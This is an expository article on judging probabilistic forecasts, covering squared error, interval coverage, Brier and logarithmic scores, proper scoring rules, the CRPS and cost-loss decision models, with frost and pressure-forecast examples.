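# Judging probabilistic forecasts: beyond squared error and interval coverage

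## Probabilistic forecasts, squared error and interval coverage

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to all the values an unknown quantity might take, whereas an ordinary forecast gives a single value. Weather services, central banks, grid operators and epidemiologists issue probabilistic forecasts because the people they serve often have to act on the chance of a bad outcome rather than on the most likely one. Probabilistic forecasts are harder to judge than single-value forecasts. If a forecaster gives frost a 25% chance and frost occurs, the forecast was neither right nor wrong, and we need many such forecasts to learn how good the forecaster is.

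Probabilistic forecasts are often judged by squared error and interval coverage. Squared error is the square of the difference between the forecast's mean and the outcome. Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecaster's intervals, which should be about 90% for 90% intervals. Both are useful and easy to compute, but neither is enough on its own. Since 1950, statisticians have developed other measures, including proper scoring rules, which are penalties that are lowest on average when forecasters report their honest beliefs.

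According to *An Interval-Score ROC Curve for Assessment, Calibration and Ensembling of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2026), forecasting began as the prediction of single numbers, and explicit statements of uncertainty became standard in epidemiology, energy and finance only in recent decades. In 2007, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery cited the example of the Bank of England's quarterly inflation report, which gives probabilities for future inflation. But in *Beyond Point Forecasts*, Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier surveys of forecasting methods and found that many still focus on the accuracy of single-number forecasts and treat probabilities as a supplement.

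### The predictive distribution and its summaries

Suppose a forecaster has to predict the coming night's minimum temperature, Y, at a weather station. The forecaster issues a normal distribution with a mean of 2 °C and a standard deviation of 3 °C. This full probability distribution for the unknown quantity is called the predictive distribution and is usually written F.

F is most convenient in its cumulative form. For any temperature x, F(x) is the probability that the minimum will be x or lower. To find the chance of frost, one asks how far 0 °C lies from the mean in units of the standard deviation, which is (0 − 2)/3, or about −0.67. A table of the normal distribution puts a quarter of the probability below that point, so F(0) is about 0.25. A few other values of the same forecast:

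| Temperature x | −2.9 °C | 0 °C | 2 °C | 4 °C | 6.9 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(x), the chance of a minimum at or below x | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

The table can also be read from a probability in the second row to the temperature above it, which is called a quantile. The 5% quantile of the forecast is −2.9 °C, because the forecaster sees a 5% chance of a minimum at or below that temperature. The 50% quantile, or median, is 2 °C.

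A central prediction interval leaves out the same amount of probability at each end, so the central 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, here from about −2.9 to 6.9 °C. The central 50% interval runs from about 0 to 4 °C. For a normal distribution, the 90% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.645 standard deviations, which here is 1.645 × 3, or about 4.9 °C, either side of the mean. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, warned that this formula depends on the assumption of normality, and advised forecasters to check that their errors are at least roughly normal before using it. He also distinguished prediction intervals from confidence intervals. A confidence interval is an estimate of a fixed but unknown parameter, such as the long-run average January minimum at the station. A prediction interval is for a single future value, which would vary even if the forecaster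 knew every parameter exactly.

A point forecast is a single number issued in place of the whole distribution. Forecasters who start from a distribution usually issue its mean or median, as *Time Series based Ensemble Model Output Statistics for Temperature Forecasts Postprocessing* (2024) notes. The mean and median for tonight's temperature are both 2 °C because a normal distribution is symmetric, but they can be far apart for skewed quantities such as rainfall or repair costs.

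Point forecasts, quantiles and intervals are all summaries of F, and the full distribution can't be recovered from a summary. A point forecast of 2 °C is consistent with tonight's forecast, which gives a one-in-four chance of frost. It is equally consistent with a normal distribution with mean 2 °C and standard deviation 0.5 °C, which gives a chance of about one in 30,000. A gardener with seedlings outside would want to know which distribution the forecaster meant.

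Separate forecasts for each night don't determine the chance of frost on several nights together. Suppose the forecaster issues the same distribution for tonight and tomorrow, with a 25% chance of frost each night. The chance of frost on both nights is about 6% if the nights are independent, but 25% if they always freeze together. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this point. It concludes that questions about a whole stretch of time require either simulated paths through it or an added assumption about how one step depends on another. The paper also surveys recent time-series foundation models, which are large models that can forecast a new series with little or no further training. Two-thirds of them produced only point forecasts or a separate formula-based distribution for each time step.

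### Squared error

If the overnight minimum turns out to be −1 °C, the point forecast of 2 °C is off by three degrees and its squared error is 3² = 9. If the minimum is 1 °C, the squared error is 1. Squaring penalizes warm and cold misses of the same size equally. It also penalizes large misses disproportionately, so one miss of six degrees counts as much as four misses of three.

A single night says little about a forecaster, since a careless guess will sometimes land on the outcome and a careful forecast will sometimes miss. The remedy is to average. Write S(x, y) for the penalty when the point forecast is x and the outcome is y; statisticians call S a scoring function. Over n nights the mean score is

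(1/n) × [S(x₁, y₁) + S(x₂, y₂) + … + S(xₙ, yₙ)].

If the point forecasts for three nights are 2, 4 and −1 °C and the minima are −1, 5 and 1 °C, the squared errors are 9, 1 and 4, and the mean squared error is about 4.7. Many authors report its square root, here about 2.2, because it is in degrees rather than squared degrees. Taking the root never changes which of two forecasters has the lower error.

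Why square the error, when one could simply take its size? The best reason has to do with the mean. Suppose that the forecaster believes the distribution F, with mean 2 and standard deviation 3, and considers reporting some number x. The miss x − Y splits into two parts, the distance from x to the mean and the distance from the mean to the outcome. Squaring the sum gives the two squares and a cross term, and the cross term averages to zero because outcomes fall above and below the mean in balance. What remains is

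expected squared error = 3² + (x − 2)².

The first part is the spread the forecaster expects in the weather, and no choice of x can reduce it. The second part is zero only at x = 2. A report of 2 °C has an expected penalty of 9, while a report of 0 °C, perhaps from a cautious forecaster, has an expected penalty of 13. The argument doesn't depend on the bell shape, so the mean minimizes the expected squared error for any distribution with finite variance. If the penalty is instead the absolute error, the size of the miss without squaring, the median minimizes the expected penalty.

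Squared error is therefore the right measure when the user needs the mean, as many do. Suppose a town pays 400 euros to grit its roads on each frosty night. On a night with a 25% chance of frost, the mean cost is 0.25 × 400 = 100 euros, but the median is zero because the town will probably pay nothing. To budget for sixty such nights, the treasurer should set aside 60 × 100 = 6,000 euros, which covers the expected fifteen frosts. Adding up the medians would give a budget of zero. In the multi-author survey *Forecasting* (2020), Stephan Kolassa describes the same problem in retail, where the forecast that minimises absolute error may well be a flat zero for a product that sells only occasionally.

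The mean of a total is the sum of the means of its parts, but the same is not true of medians in general. This matters when an organisation forecasts both the parts and the total, such as sales by shop and sales for the whole chain. Among the error measures in everyday use, only squared error and measures built directly from it have best point forecasts that are sure to agree across the levels. *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* makes this claim about all error measures, but Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that infinitely many other scoring functions also reward a forecast of the mean, as *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) recounts. Squared error is much the simplest of them.

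*Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* gives a second reason for using squared error, based on the normal distribution. Suppose forecasters all use a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 °C and differ only over where to centre it. Then the forecaster with the lowest total squared error is also the one whose curves, taken together, gave the highest probability density to the outcomes. In this special case, squared error evaluates the whole distribution, because only the centre varies between forecasters.

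Squared error became close to universal in parts of the research literature. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) surveyed the 2008 volumes of twelve leading journals in forecasting, statistics, econometrics and meteorology. It counted an article as a forecasting paper if a table or figure summarized predictive performance as a mean score, or as a simple transformation of one such as the root mean squared error. Of the 208 forecasting papers, 177 (85%) used squared error. These included 58 of 63 in *Monthly Weather Review*, all 19 in the *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Meteorological Society*, and 21 of 32 in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. In the *International Journal of Forecasting*, 10 papers used absolute error and 8 used absolute percentage error (the size of the error as a percentage of the outcome); some papers used more than one measure.

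The count covers only papers that scored point forecasts, so it would omit an article that judged only full distributions, and it covers researchers rather than firms. Gneiting also collected four surveys of business practice, published between 1982 and 2007. In the earliest, 27% of respondents used squared error. In the other three, 10% or less did, and absolute percentage error was the most common measure, at 44 to 52%. *Time Series Analysis in Machine Learning* (2026) still lists root mean squared error among the three most common measures for point forecasts, along with absolute error and absolute percentage error.

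### Interval coverage

The second habit is to check the interval's coverage. Tonight's central 90% interval runs from −2.9 to 6.9 °C, and the 90% is its nominal coverage, the share of outcomes that such intervals are supposed to contain. A minimum of −1 °C falls inside, but a single hit or miss proves very little, since 90% intervals with correct coverage still miss one outcome in ten on average. One therefore collects intervals from many nights, counts the outcomes that fall inside them, and compares the share with 90%.

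Over 200 nights, an honest forecaster's 90% intervals should contain about 180 of the minima. If the nights are independent, the standard deviation of that count is the square root of 200 × 0.9 × 0.1, a little over 4, so anything from about 172 to 188 is unremarkable. Suppose an overconfident forecaster issues a standard deviation of 2 °C on nights when 3 °C would be right. The "90%" intervals are then the mean plus or minus 3.3 °C, and they contain only about 73% of the minima, or 145 out of 200, which is too few to attribute to chance.

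Coverage is an easy check of a forecaster's honesty. It does not require knowing how the forecaster produced the intervals, and it does not depend on units, so one can pool forecasts of temperature, wind speed and sales. The result is a percentage that a lay reader can compare with the one the forecaster promised.

Chatfield reported that prediction intervals tend to be too narrow, so they contain the outcome less often than their stated level. He attributed this to forecasters fitting a model to past data and then treating it as the truth, although the model may be wrong and the world may change after the fitting. Coverage was also low in *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on business data tasks, some of which ask for a forecast with an 80% interval. With all tasks weighted equally, these intervals contained the outcome 46% of the time. Hard-to-predict data does not fully explain the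 shortfall, because a simpler method did better on the 32 series where the comparison was possible. An 80% interval around a forecast of no change contained the outcome for 21 of those series (66%), compared with 45% for the agents' intervals.

Nominal coverage applies to each interval separately, which readers of a week's forecast easily forget. Chatfield gives the example of a firm that forecasts monthly sales for the coming year, with a 95% interval for each month. The chance that at least one month's sales fall outside their interval is much greater than 5%. For seven independent nights with 90% intervals, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. A forecaster who wants to cover all seven nightly minima with 90% probability needs wider intervals.

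Squared error uses only the mean of the predictive distribution. Interval coverage measures how often outcomes fall inside the intervals, regardless of how wide the intervals are.

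## Scores that reward an honest probability, 1950 to 1976

A score for a whole predictive distribution must depend on more than the distribution's mean or interval endpoints, and it should give forecasters no reason to report anything but their beliefs. Statisticians first solved this problem for yes/no events such as frost, where a single probability determines the whole distribution. They later extended the solution to quantities such as temperature.

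### Brier's score for a probability

Weather forecasters were using probabilities before there was any good way to score them. The economist K. C. Border's 2019 lecture notes, *Convexity and incentive design*, trace the practice to W. E. Cooke, who attached rough probabilities to forecasts in Western Australia in 1905. An American meteorologist objected that the public wanted its forecasts "in unequivocal terms".

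Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a score that would not encourage forecasters to hedge, and he proposed one in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Forecasters who know how they will be scored may find it easier to work out which forecast will score well than to predict the weather, and may then forecast something they don't believe.

In its modern form, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecaster gives frost a 25% chance and frost occurs, the score is (0.25 − 1)², or about 0.56. If there is no frost, it is 0.25², or about 0.06. Brier's original formula adds the squared differences for "frost" and "no frost", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern score for a yes/no event.

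Brier illustrated his score with ten rain forecasts, which received 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart could have done no better than 0.42, by saying 30% every time. Saying 20% every time, perhaps because that was the long-run frequency, would have scored 0.44.

The Brier score has the same form as the squared error of a temperature forecast, but it evaluates the entire forecast distribution of a yes-or-no event, because the mean of a quantity coded 0 or 1 is the probability of a 1, which determines the whole distribution. If the minimum is −1 °C, tonight's forecast and the narrow one with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C have the same squared error, because they share a mean. Their Brier scores for frost are 0.56 and almost exactly 1, because the narrow forecast gave frost almost no probability.

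### Proper and improper scores

Why square the difference? The absolute difference between probability and outcome seems just as natural, but it encourages forecasters to exaggerate. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 0.7 and considers reporting q. With probability 0.7 it rains and she pays 1 − q. With probability 0.3 it stays dry and she pays q. Her expected penalty is

0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q,

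which falls as q rises. An honest report of 0.7 costs 0.42 on average and a report of 1 costs 0.30, so she should say that rain is certain. Under this score, anyone who thinks an event more likely than not does best to call it certain.

With the Brier score, her expected penalty is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21.

This is lowest at q = 0.7. The 0.21 comes from uncertainty she can't avoid, and the squared term is the amount added when she reports any other probability.

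The statistician I. J. Good suggested another way to encourage accurate probabilities in *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), a paper based on his September 1951 lecture to the Royal Statistical Society. His logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If our forecaster believes the probability is 0.7 and reports q, the expected score is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). Its slope is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.7. The table compares the three scores for this forecaster.

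| Reported probability | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected absolute score | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Expected logarithmic score | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.76 | infinite |

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a predictive distribution once the outcome is known. S(P, Q) is the expected penalty for reporting P when the forecaster believes Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, which means that no report has a lower expected penalty than the forecaster's true belief. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q, so that every other report has a higher expected penalty.

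A score that is proper but not strictly proper may not penalize a dishonest forecast. A score that gives everyone the same penalty is proper, as Border points out, but useless. The share of occasions on which the category forecast as most likely fails to occur is also proper, but a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 does equally well by reporting 0.51 or 1, since rain is the more likely category either way. Squared error on a temperature is also proper but not strictly proper, since it rewards honesty only about the mean.

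Brier worked out the best constant forecast and asserted that his score would also encourage honesty when forecasts vary. Border finds his argument hard to follow and credits Good with a proof for the logarithmic score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement, in 1956, of the general concept of a score that rewards honesty. The name "proper" for such scores seems to date from a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open still uses Brier's score, and Metaculus, a similar site, uses the logarithmic score.

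Adjusting a proper score can easily make it improper. Meteorologists often report a skill score, which is the forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the improvement a perfect forecast would make. This helps when some places are harder to forecast than others. But in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005; journal version 2007), Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. The effect may be small, since Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from hedging under a Brier skill score becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

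### What all proper scores have in common

McCarthy, and later Leonard Savage, found a description that covers every proper score for a finite set of outcomes, apart from some technical exceptions. The description is easiest to understand for a single yes/no event.

Fix a report q. It earns some penalty S(q, 1) if the event happens and another, S(q, 0), if it doesn't. A person who believes p therefore expects the report q to cost

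p × S(q, 1) + (1 − p) × S(q, 0).

As p varies, this is a straight line, and each possible report has its own. Let H(p) be the expected penalty of someone who believes p and reports it. If the score is proper, no line can pass below the curve H, because then someone could gain by lying. The line for q touches the curve at p = q, where the report is honest. H is therefore the lower edge of a family of straight lines. Such an edge is always concave, so it bends downward like an arch or is straight in places.

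The argument also works in reverse, which gives a recipe for making proper scores. Draw any concave curve H on the interval from 0 to 1. For each report q, draw the tangent at q, and read off its heights at the two ends:

S(q, 1) = H(q) + (1 − q)H′(q) and S(q, 0) = H(q) − qH′(q).

The score is strictly proper if the curve has no straight stretches. If a forecaster believes p but reports q, the extra penalty she expects is the vertical gap at p between the curve and its tangent at q. Statisticians call this gap a divergence. It is never negative, and under a strictly proper score it is zero only when she reports p.

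The Brier score comes from H(p) = p(1 − p), whose slope is 1 − 2p. The score is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)(1 − 2q) = (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. The divergence is (p − q)², as in the rain example.

The logarithmic score comes from Shannon's entropy, H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), a standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. The slope of H is ln(1 − p) − ln p, and the two formulas simplify to −ln q and −ln(1 − q). The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

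The absolute score fails because its lines are not tangents. The expected penalty for honest reporting is 2p(1 − p), which is concave, as it should be, but the line for a report of 0.7 is too shallow where it meets that curve, so it crosses it. Someone who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6 and 0.46 for reporting 0.7.

Since there are infinitely many concave curves, there are infinitely many proper scores, and they differ in which mistakes they treat as serious. Suppose one forecaster believes 0.01 and reports 0.0001, and another believes 0.5 and reports 0.4901. The Brier score charges both the same excess, about 0.0001, because both moved by 0.0099. The logarithmic score charges the second about 0.0002 and the first about 0.036, because calling a one-in-a-hundred event one in ten thousand is a large error in relative terms. Anyone who uses probabilities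 of rare events, such as an insurer, has good reason to prefer the logarithmic charge. (Each proper score can also be read as an average over simple decision problems, which gives a more practical basis for the choice.)

The same argument works for more than two outcomes, with planes in place of lines. Arlo Hendrickson and Robert Buehler extended the result to probability densities in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a version for general sets of outcomes.

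### The continuous ranked probability score

The overnight minimum temperature is not a yes/no event, but one can turn it into many. A minimum at or below any threshold x is an event with forecast probability F(x). The next morning it has either happened or not, and one can compute its Brier score. In 1976 James Matheson and Robert Winkler added up these scores over all thresholds to get what is now called the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

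CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome y is at or below x and 0 otherwise.

Suppose tonight's minimum is −1 °C. At the 0 °C threshold, the forecast gave a 25% chance to an event that happened, so the Brier score is 0.56. At 4 °C it gave 75%, for a score of 0.06. At −2.9 °C it gave 5% to an event that did not happen, for a score of 0.0025. The scores are highest near the outcome and fade away on both sides. The area under them is the CRPS. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this area has an exact formula. With z = (y − μ)/σ,

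CRPS = σ × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. Here z = −1, and the formula gives 3 × (0.683 + 0.484 − 0.564), or about 1.81 °C.

The sum of these Brier scores is proper because each one is. The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, and a forecaster who believes G but reports F should expect a CRPS higher by the area under (F(x) − G(x))². The CRPS therefore penalizes the narrow forecast, with its standard deviation of 0.5 °C, for overconfidence. If the true standard deviation is 3 °C, the narrow forecast has an average CRPS of 2.14 °C, compared with 1.69 °C for the honest one.

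Many forecasts come as a set of simulated values with no formula for F. For these there is an equivalent form,

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

in which X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from the forecast's draws to the outcome, and the second is half the average distance between one draw and another. For tonight's forecast they are 3.50 and 1.69, which again gives 1.81.

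The second term, which gives credit for spread, is needed to make the score proper. Without it, forecasters would do best to put all their probability on the median. Squaring the distances would not fix this. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a criterion from the literature on model choice that adds the forecast's variance to the squared error of its mean. Under that criterion, someone who believes tonight's forecast would expect a penalty of 9 + 9 = 18 for reporting it honestly, but only 9 for reporting 2 °C with certainty.

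To estimate the CRPS from simulated values, one replaces the expectations with averages. If the values are a sample from a larger distribution, Waghmare and Ziegel leave out the comparison of each value with itself, which removes a bias noticeable in small samples. They add that sorting the values first avoids comparing every pair, so the score is quick to compute even for thousands of simulations.

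A third form uses quantiles. The quantile score at level α is a penalty of α times the gap if the outcome is above the reported quantile, and 1 − α times the gap if it is below. The outcome was 7.9 degrees below tonight's 95% quantile of 6.9 °C, so the penalty is 0.05 × 7.9, or about 0.40. It was 1.9 degrees above the 5% quantile of −2.9 °C, so the penalty there is 0.05 × 1.9, or about 0.10. The penalty for the median is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

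These unequal penalties give forecasters the best expected score when they report the quantile they believe. Raising the reported 95% quantile by 0.01 degrees adds 0.0005 to the penalty if the outcome is lower and subtracts 0.0095 if it is higher. The expected increase and decrease are equal when the outcome has a 95% chance of being lower. Averaging the quantile scores over all levels from 0 to 1 and doubling the result gives the CRPS, so a forecaster who issues only a few quantiles can still get an approximate CRPS.

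### The logarithmic score or the CRPS

For a quantity such as temperature, the logarithmic score uses the probability density at the outcome. Tonight's forecast had a density of 0.081 per degree at −1 °C, so its score is −ln 0.081, or about 2.52. The table compares this score with the narrow forecast's.

| Score when the minimum is −1 °C | Standard deviation 3 °C | Standard deviation 0.5 °C |
|---|---|---|
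| Squared error of the mean | 9 | 9 |
| Brier score for frost | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| CRPS | 1.81 | 2.72 |
| Logarithmic score | 2.52 | 18.2 |

Both strictly proper scores rank the wider forecast higher, but by very different margins. With a normal forecast, the logarithmic penalty grows with the square of the miss measured in standard deviations, and the narrow forecast missed by six standard deviations. The CRPS grows only in proportion to the miss. If a forecaster gives zero probability or density to an outcome that then occurs, the logarithmic score is infinite, and no later forecast can offset it.

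Whether this harshness is a fault depends on what one wants to know. If an event happens after a forecaster called it impossible, the forecast was wrong, and anyone who had bet accordingly would be ruined. Minimizing the logarithmic score is the same as maximum likelihood, the standard method for fitting models. The difference between two forecasters' total scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which Good called the weight of evidence. But a few bad forecasts can dominate the average score, making it a poor guide to ordinary performance. Gneiting and Raftery found the CRPS less sensitive to outliers and recommended it as an alternative.

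Another difference is that the logarithmic score is local, meaning it depends on the forecast only through the density at the value that occurred. José Bernardo argued in 1979 that nothing else should count when judging a scientist's final conclusions. He also proved that, under regularity conditions, the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper score with this property. But a local score does not reward a forecast for putting probability near the value that occurred. Suppose the temperature turns out to be −1 °C, and two forecasts gave that value the same density, but one put most of its remaining probability between −3 and 1 °C while the other put it around 15 °C. Their logarithmic scores are equal, although the first would have been much more useful to a gardener. The CRPS takes distance into account and would clearly favour the first.

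The logarithmic score also needs a density. A rainfall forecast usually has a lump of probability at exactly zero, and a set of simulated values has no density until someone smooths it. The CRPS handles both. In a forecasting competition held in Southampton in April 2005, entrants submitted continuous densities for discrete values. Gneiting and Raftery describe how the logarithmic score encouraged entrants to place artificially high spikes of density on the possible values. Scoring the probabilities of those values, or using a score based on F, would have removed the problem.

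The CRPS is in the units of the outcome, so a score of 1.81 °C is easy to interpret. For a point forecast it equals the absolute error, so point forecasts and distributions can be compared on the same scale. A forecast of "2 °C" would have scored 3 °C last night. The logarithmic score has no such everyday interpretation, but differences between forecasters' scores do not depend on the scale of measurement. Switching from wind speed to its logarithm changes every forecaster's logarithmic score for a given outcome by the same amount, but it can change which forecaster has the lower CRPS.

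The CRPS has a related weakness when it is averaged over unlike cases. Suppose the true standard deviation is 3 °C at an inland station and 0.3 °C at a coastal one, and a forecaster doubles both. The expected excess in the logarithmic score is 0.32 at each station. In the CRPS it is 0.27 °C inland and 0.027 °C on the coast, so the average mostly reflects the inland station. Waghmare and Ziegel cite 2023 work by David Bolin and Jonas Wallin, who considered this a distortion and proposed a scaled CRPS to correct it. A user who loses the same amount for every degree of error might well think the original weighting is right.

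### A misleading score in the Pacific Northwest

Gneiting and Raftery used real forecasts to test how much propriety matters. The University of Washington ran a weather model five times for each forecast, starting from the analyses of different weather centres. They took the model's 48-hour forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest for the first half of 2000 and matched them with 16,015 observations. The five runs differed too little from each other. The mean of the runs had a root mean squared error of 3.30 millibars, about 1.55 times the typical standard deviation among them, which was 2.13 millibars.

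The natural repair is to issue a normal distribution centred on the mean of the five runs, with a standard deviation equal to theirs multiplied by some factor. Gneiting and Raftery tried factors between 0 and 5 and recorded which one did best under each score. The CRPS, the logarithmic score, and the density-based quadratic and spherical scores were proper. The other two scores were improper. The linear score is the forecast density at the outcome. The other is the forecast probability within 1 millibar of the outcome, which meteorologists had already used to assess this kind of forecast.

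| Score | Proper | Best factor |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | yes | 1.62 |
| Spherical score | yes | 1.84 |
| Quadratic score | yes | 2.18 |
| Logarithmic score | yes | 2.41 |
| Density at the outcome | no | 0.05 |
| Probability within 1 millibar | no | 0.02 |

All four proper scores improved when the forecasts were made wider. The two improper scores were best at a standard deviation of around a tenth of a millibar or less, though typical errors were over 3 millibars. An analyst relying on either improper score would have concluded that the forecasts were almost free of uncertainty.

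The cause is the same as with the absolute score for rain. Under tonight's temperature forecast, an honest forecaster expects a density of 0.094 at the outcome. She would raise that to about 0.133 by moving all the probability into a tight spike at 2 °C. The spike usually misses and scores zero, but its rare hits score high enough to give it the higher average.

The proper scores were best at different widening factors, because every factor gave an imperfect forecast and proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently. The logarithmic score was best at the largest of these factors because the five runs sometimes nearly coincided, which produced very narrow distributions and huge penalties when the pressure fell outside them. Interval coverage did not identify a single factor either. The 50% intervals contained half of the observations at a factor of 1.78, but the 90% intervals did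 not contain nine-tenths until the factor reached 2.11.

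## Judging a forecast by the decisions it serves, 1970s to 2000s

The four proper scores in the Pacific Northwest test implied different amounts of widening for the forecasts, and propriety alone gives no reason to prefer one of them. A reason can come from the decisions people make with the forecast and how much they lose from their mistakes. Meteorologists have long had a simple model of such decisions. In *Predictability and economic value*, David Richardson of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) traces it to a 1922 paper on weather warnings by Anders Ångström.

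### The cost-loss model

Suppose a strawberry grower and an apple grower each have a crop worth 1,000 euros that a frost would destroy. The strawberry grower can cover her crop for 100 euros, but the apple grower would have to spend 400 euros on heating. Both read a forecast that gives a 25% chance of frost tonight.

Write C for the cost of protection and L for the loss it prevents. A grower who protects pays C whatever the weather. A grower who doesn't protect loses L if frost comes and nothing otherwise, so with a frost probability of p she expects to lose pL. Protection is cheaper on average when C is less than pL, or

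p > C/L.

The fraction C/L is the cost-loss ratio. It is 0.1 for the strawberry grower, who should cover her crop because covering it costs 100 euros and she would otherwise expect to lose 250. It is 0.4 for the apple grower, who should accept the risk. When the temperature falls to −1 °C he loses his apples, but his decision was sound because over a hundred such nights, with a new crop at risk each time, he would lose about 25,000 euros without heating and spend 40,000 with it.

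An error in the forecast affects a grower only if it moves the probability across her ratio. If the forecaster had said 35%, both growers would have done the same. If the strawberry grower had believed the narrow forecast, which gave frost almost no chance, she would have left her crop uncovered, raising her expected cost from 100 to 250 euros if the true chance is 25%. The apple grower would have lost nothing by believing it.

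The model assumes that protection is complete, but it is easy to adjust for partial protection. If the strawberry grower's cover saves only 800 euros' worth of fruit, she should divide its cost by 800 instead of 1,000, which raises her threshold to 0.125. The model also assumes that users care only about their average expense. Richardson shows that the same reasoning works with utilities, which are numbers for how much a person values each result. If losing one crop would bankrupt a grower, she should protect it at a lower probability than C/L.

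### From a decision to a proper score

Any decision problem can serve as a way to score forecasts. Let L(a, y) be a user's loss from taking action a when the outcome is y. A user who trusts the predictive distribution F takes the action with the lowest expected loss under F, which we can call a(F). The forecaster's penalty is then the loss that this action brings:

S(F, y) = L(a(F), y).

This score is always proper. Suppose the forecaster believes G but reports F. The user takes a(F), and her expected penalty is the average loss from a(F) under G. If she reports G instead, the user takes a(G). By definition, no available action has a lower average loss under G than a(G), so the forecaster can't gain by reporting F.

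Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, credit Grünwald and Dawid (2004) with a detailed study of this construction. It requires only that a best action exists for every forecast. Brehmer and Gneiting use it to repair improper scores by treating the report as the action. The absolute score rewards forecasters for rounding their probabilities to 0 or 1. If the scorer does the rounding, forecasters no longer have a reason to exaggerate, and the average penalty is the misclassification rate. The repair fails when the score is the forecast density at the outcome. No report is best in that case, because a forecaster can always improve her expected score by reporting a narrower spike.

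Scores built from a decision are usually not strictly proper, because many different forecasts lead to the same action. The strawberry grower covers her crop whether the forecaster says 11% or 90%, so both forecasts receive the same penalty. Having more actions to choose from doesn't always help. A baker deciding how many loaves to bake has many options, but if each unsold loaf and each missed sale has a fixed cost, the best number depends only on one quantile of demand. Two forecasts that agree on that quantile get the same score, however much they differ elsewhere.

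### Proper scores as mixtures of users

A public frost forecast serves many growers, so its score should reflect more than the strawberry grower's losses. One way is to add up the losses of users with every possible cost-loss ratio. We assume for now that each user stands to lose one unit, so protection costs c, the cost-loss ratio. For convenience, we count only avoidable costs, those beyond what a user who knew the outcome would have paid. If frost comes, an unprotected user loses 1 instead of c, so the mistake costs 1 − c. If frost doesn't come, a protected user has wasted c.

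Suppose the forecaster reports a probability q. Users with ratios below q protect and the others do not. If users with ratio c receive weight w(c), the total penalty is

S(q, 1) = ∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, taken from q to 1, if frost comes, and

S(q, 0) = ∫ c w(c) dc, taken from 0 to q, if it doesn't.

This total is proper because every user's score is proper. If all ratios have positive weight, it is also strictly proper, because any misreport leads some users to make the wrong decision. Suppose the forecaster believes 0.25 and reports 0.35. Users whose ratio c lies between those two numbers protect even though the risk doesn't justify it, and each pays c − 0.25 too much on average.

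In *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), Mark Schervish proved the converse, that apart from technical exceptions, every proper score for a yes/no event is a weighted mix of cost-loss problems, plus perhaps an amount that the forecast can't affect. The weights come from the concave curve H that generates the score. Differentiating S(q, 1) = H(q) + (1 − q)H′(q) gives (1 − q)H″(q), while differentiating the integral above gives −(1 − q)w(q). Therefore w(c) = −H″(c), so the weight on a cost-loss ratio c is how sharply H bends downward at c. The weight can't be negative because H is concave.

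The Brier score has H(p) = p(1 − p), whose second derivative is −2 everywhere. With w(c) = 2, the two integrals give (1 − q)² and q², which are the Brier scores when the event occurs and when it does not. The score therefore weights every cost-loss ratio equally.

For the logarithmic score, the weight is 1/(c(1 − c)). If frost comes, the factor 1 − c cancels and leaves the integral of 1/c from q to 1, which is −ln q. If it doesn't, the same calculation gives −ln(1 − q). The weight is 4 at c = 0.5, about 11 at c = 0.1 and about 101 at c = 0.01, and it rises in the same way as c approaches 1.

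| Share of weight | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios from 0.4 to 0.6, compared with ratios from 0.001 to 0.01 | 22 times as much | about a third as much |
| A ratio of 0.1, compared with a ratio of 0.4 | the same | 2.7 times as much |

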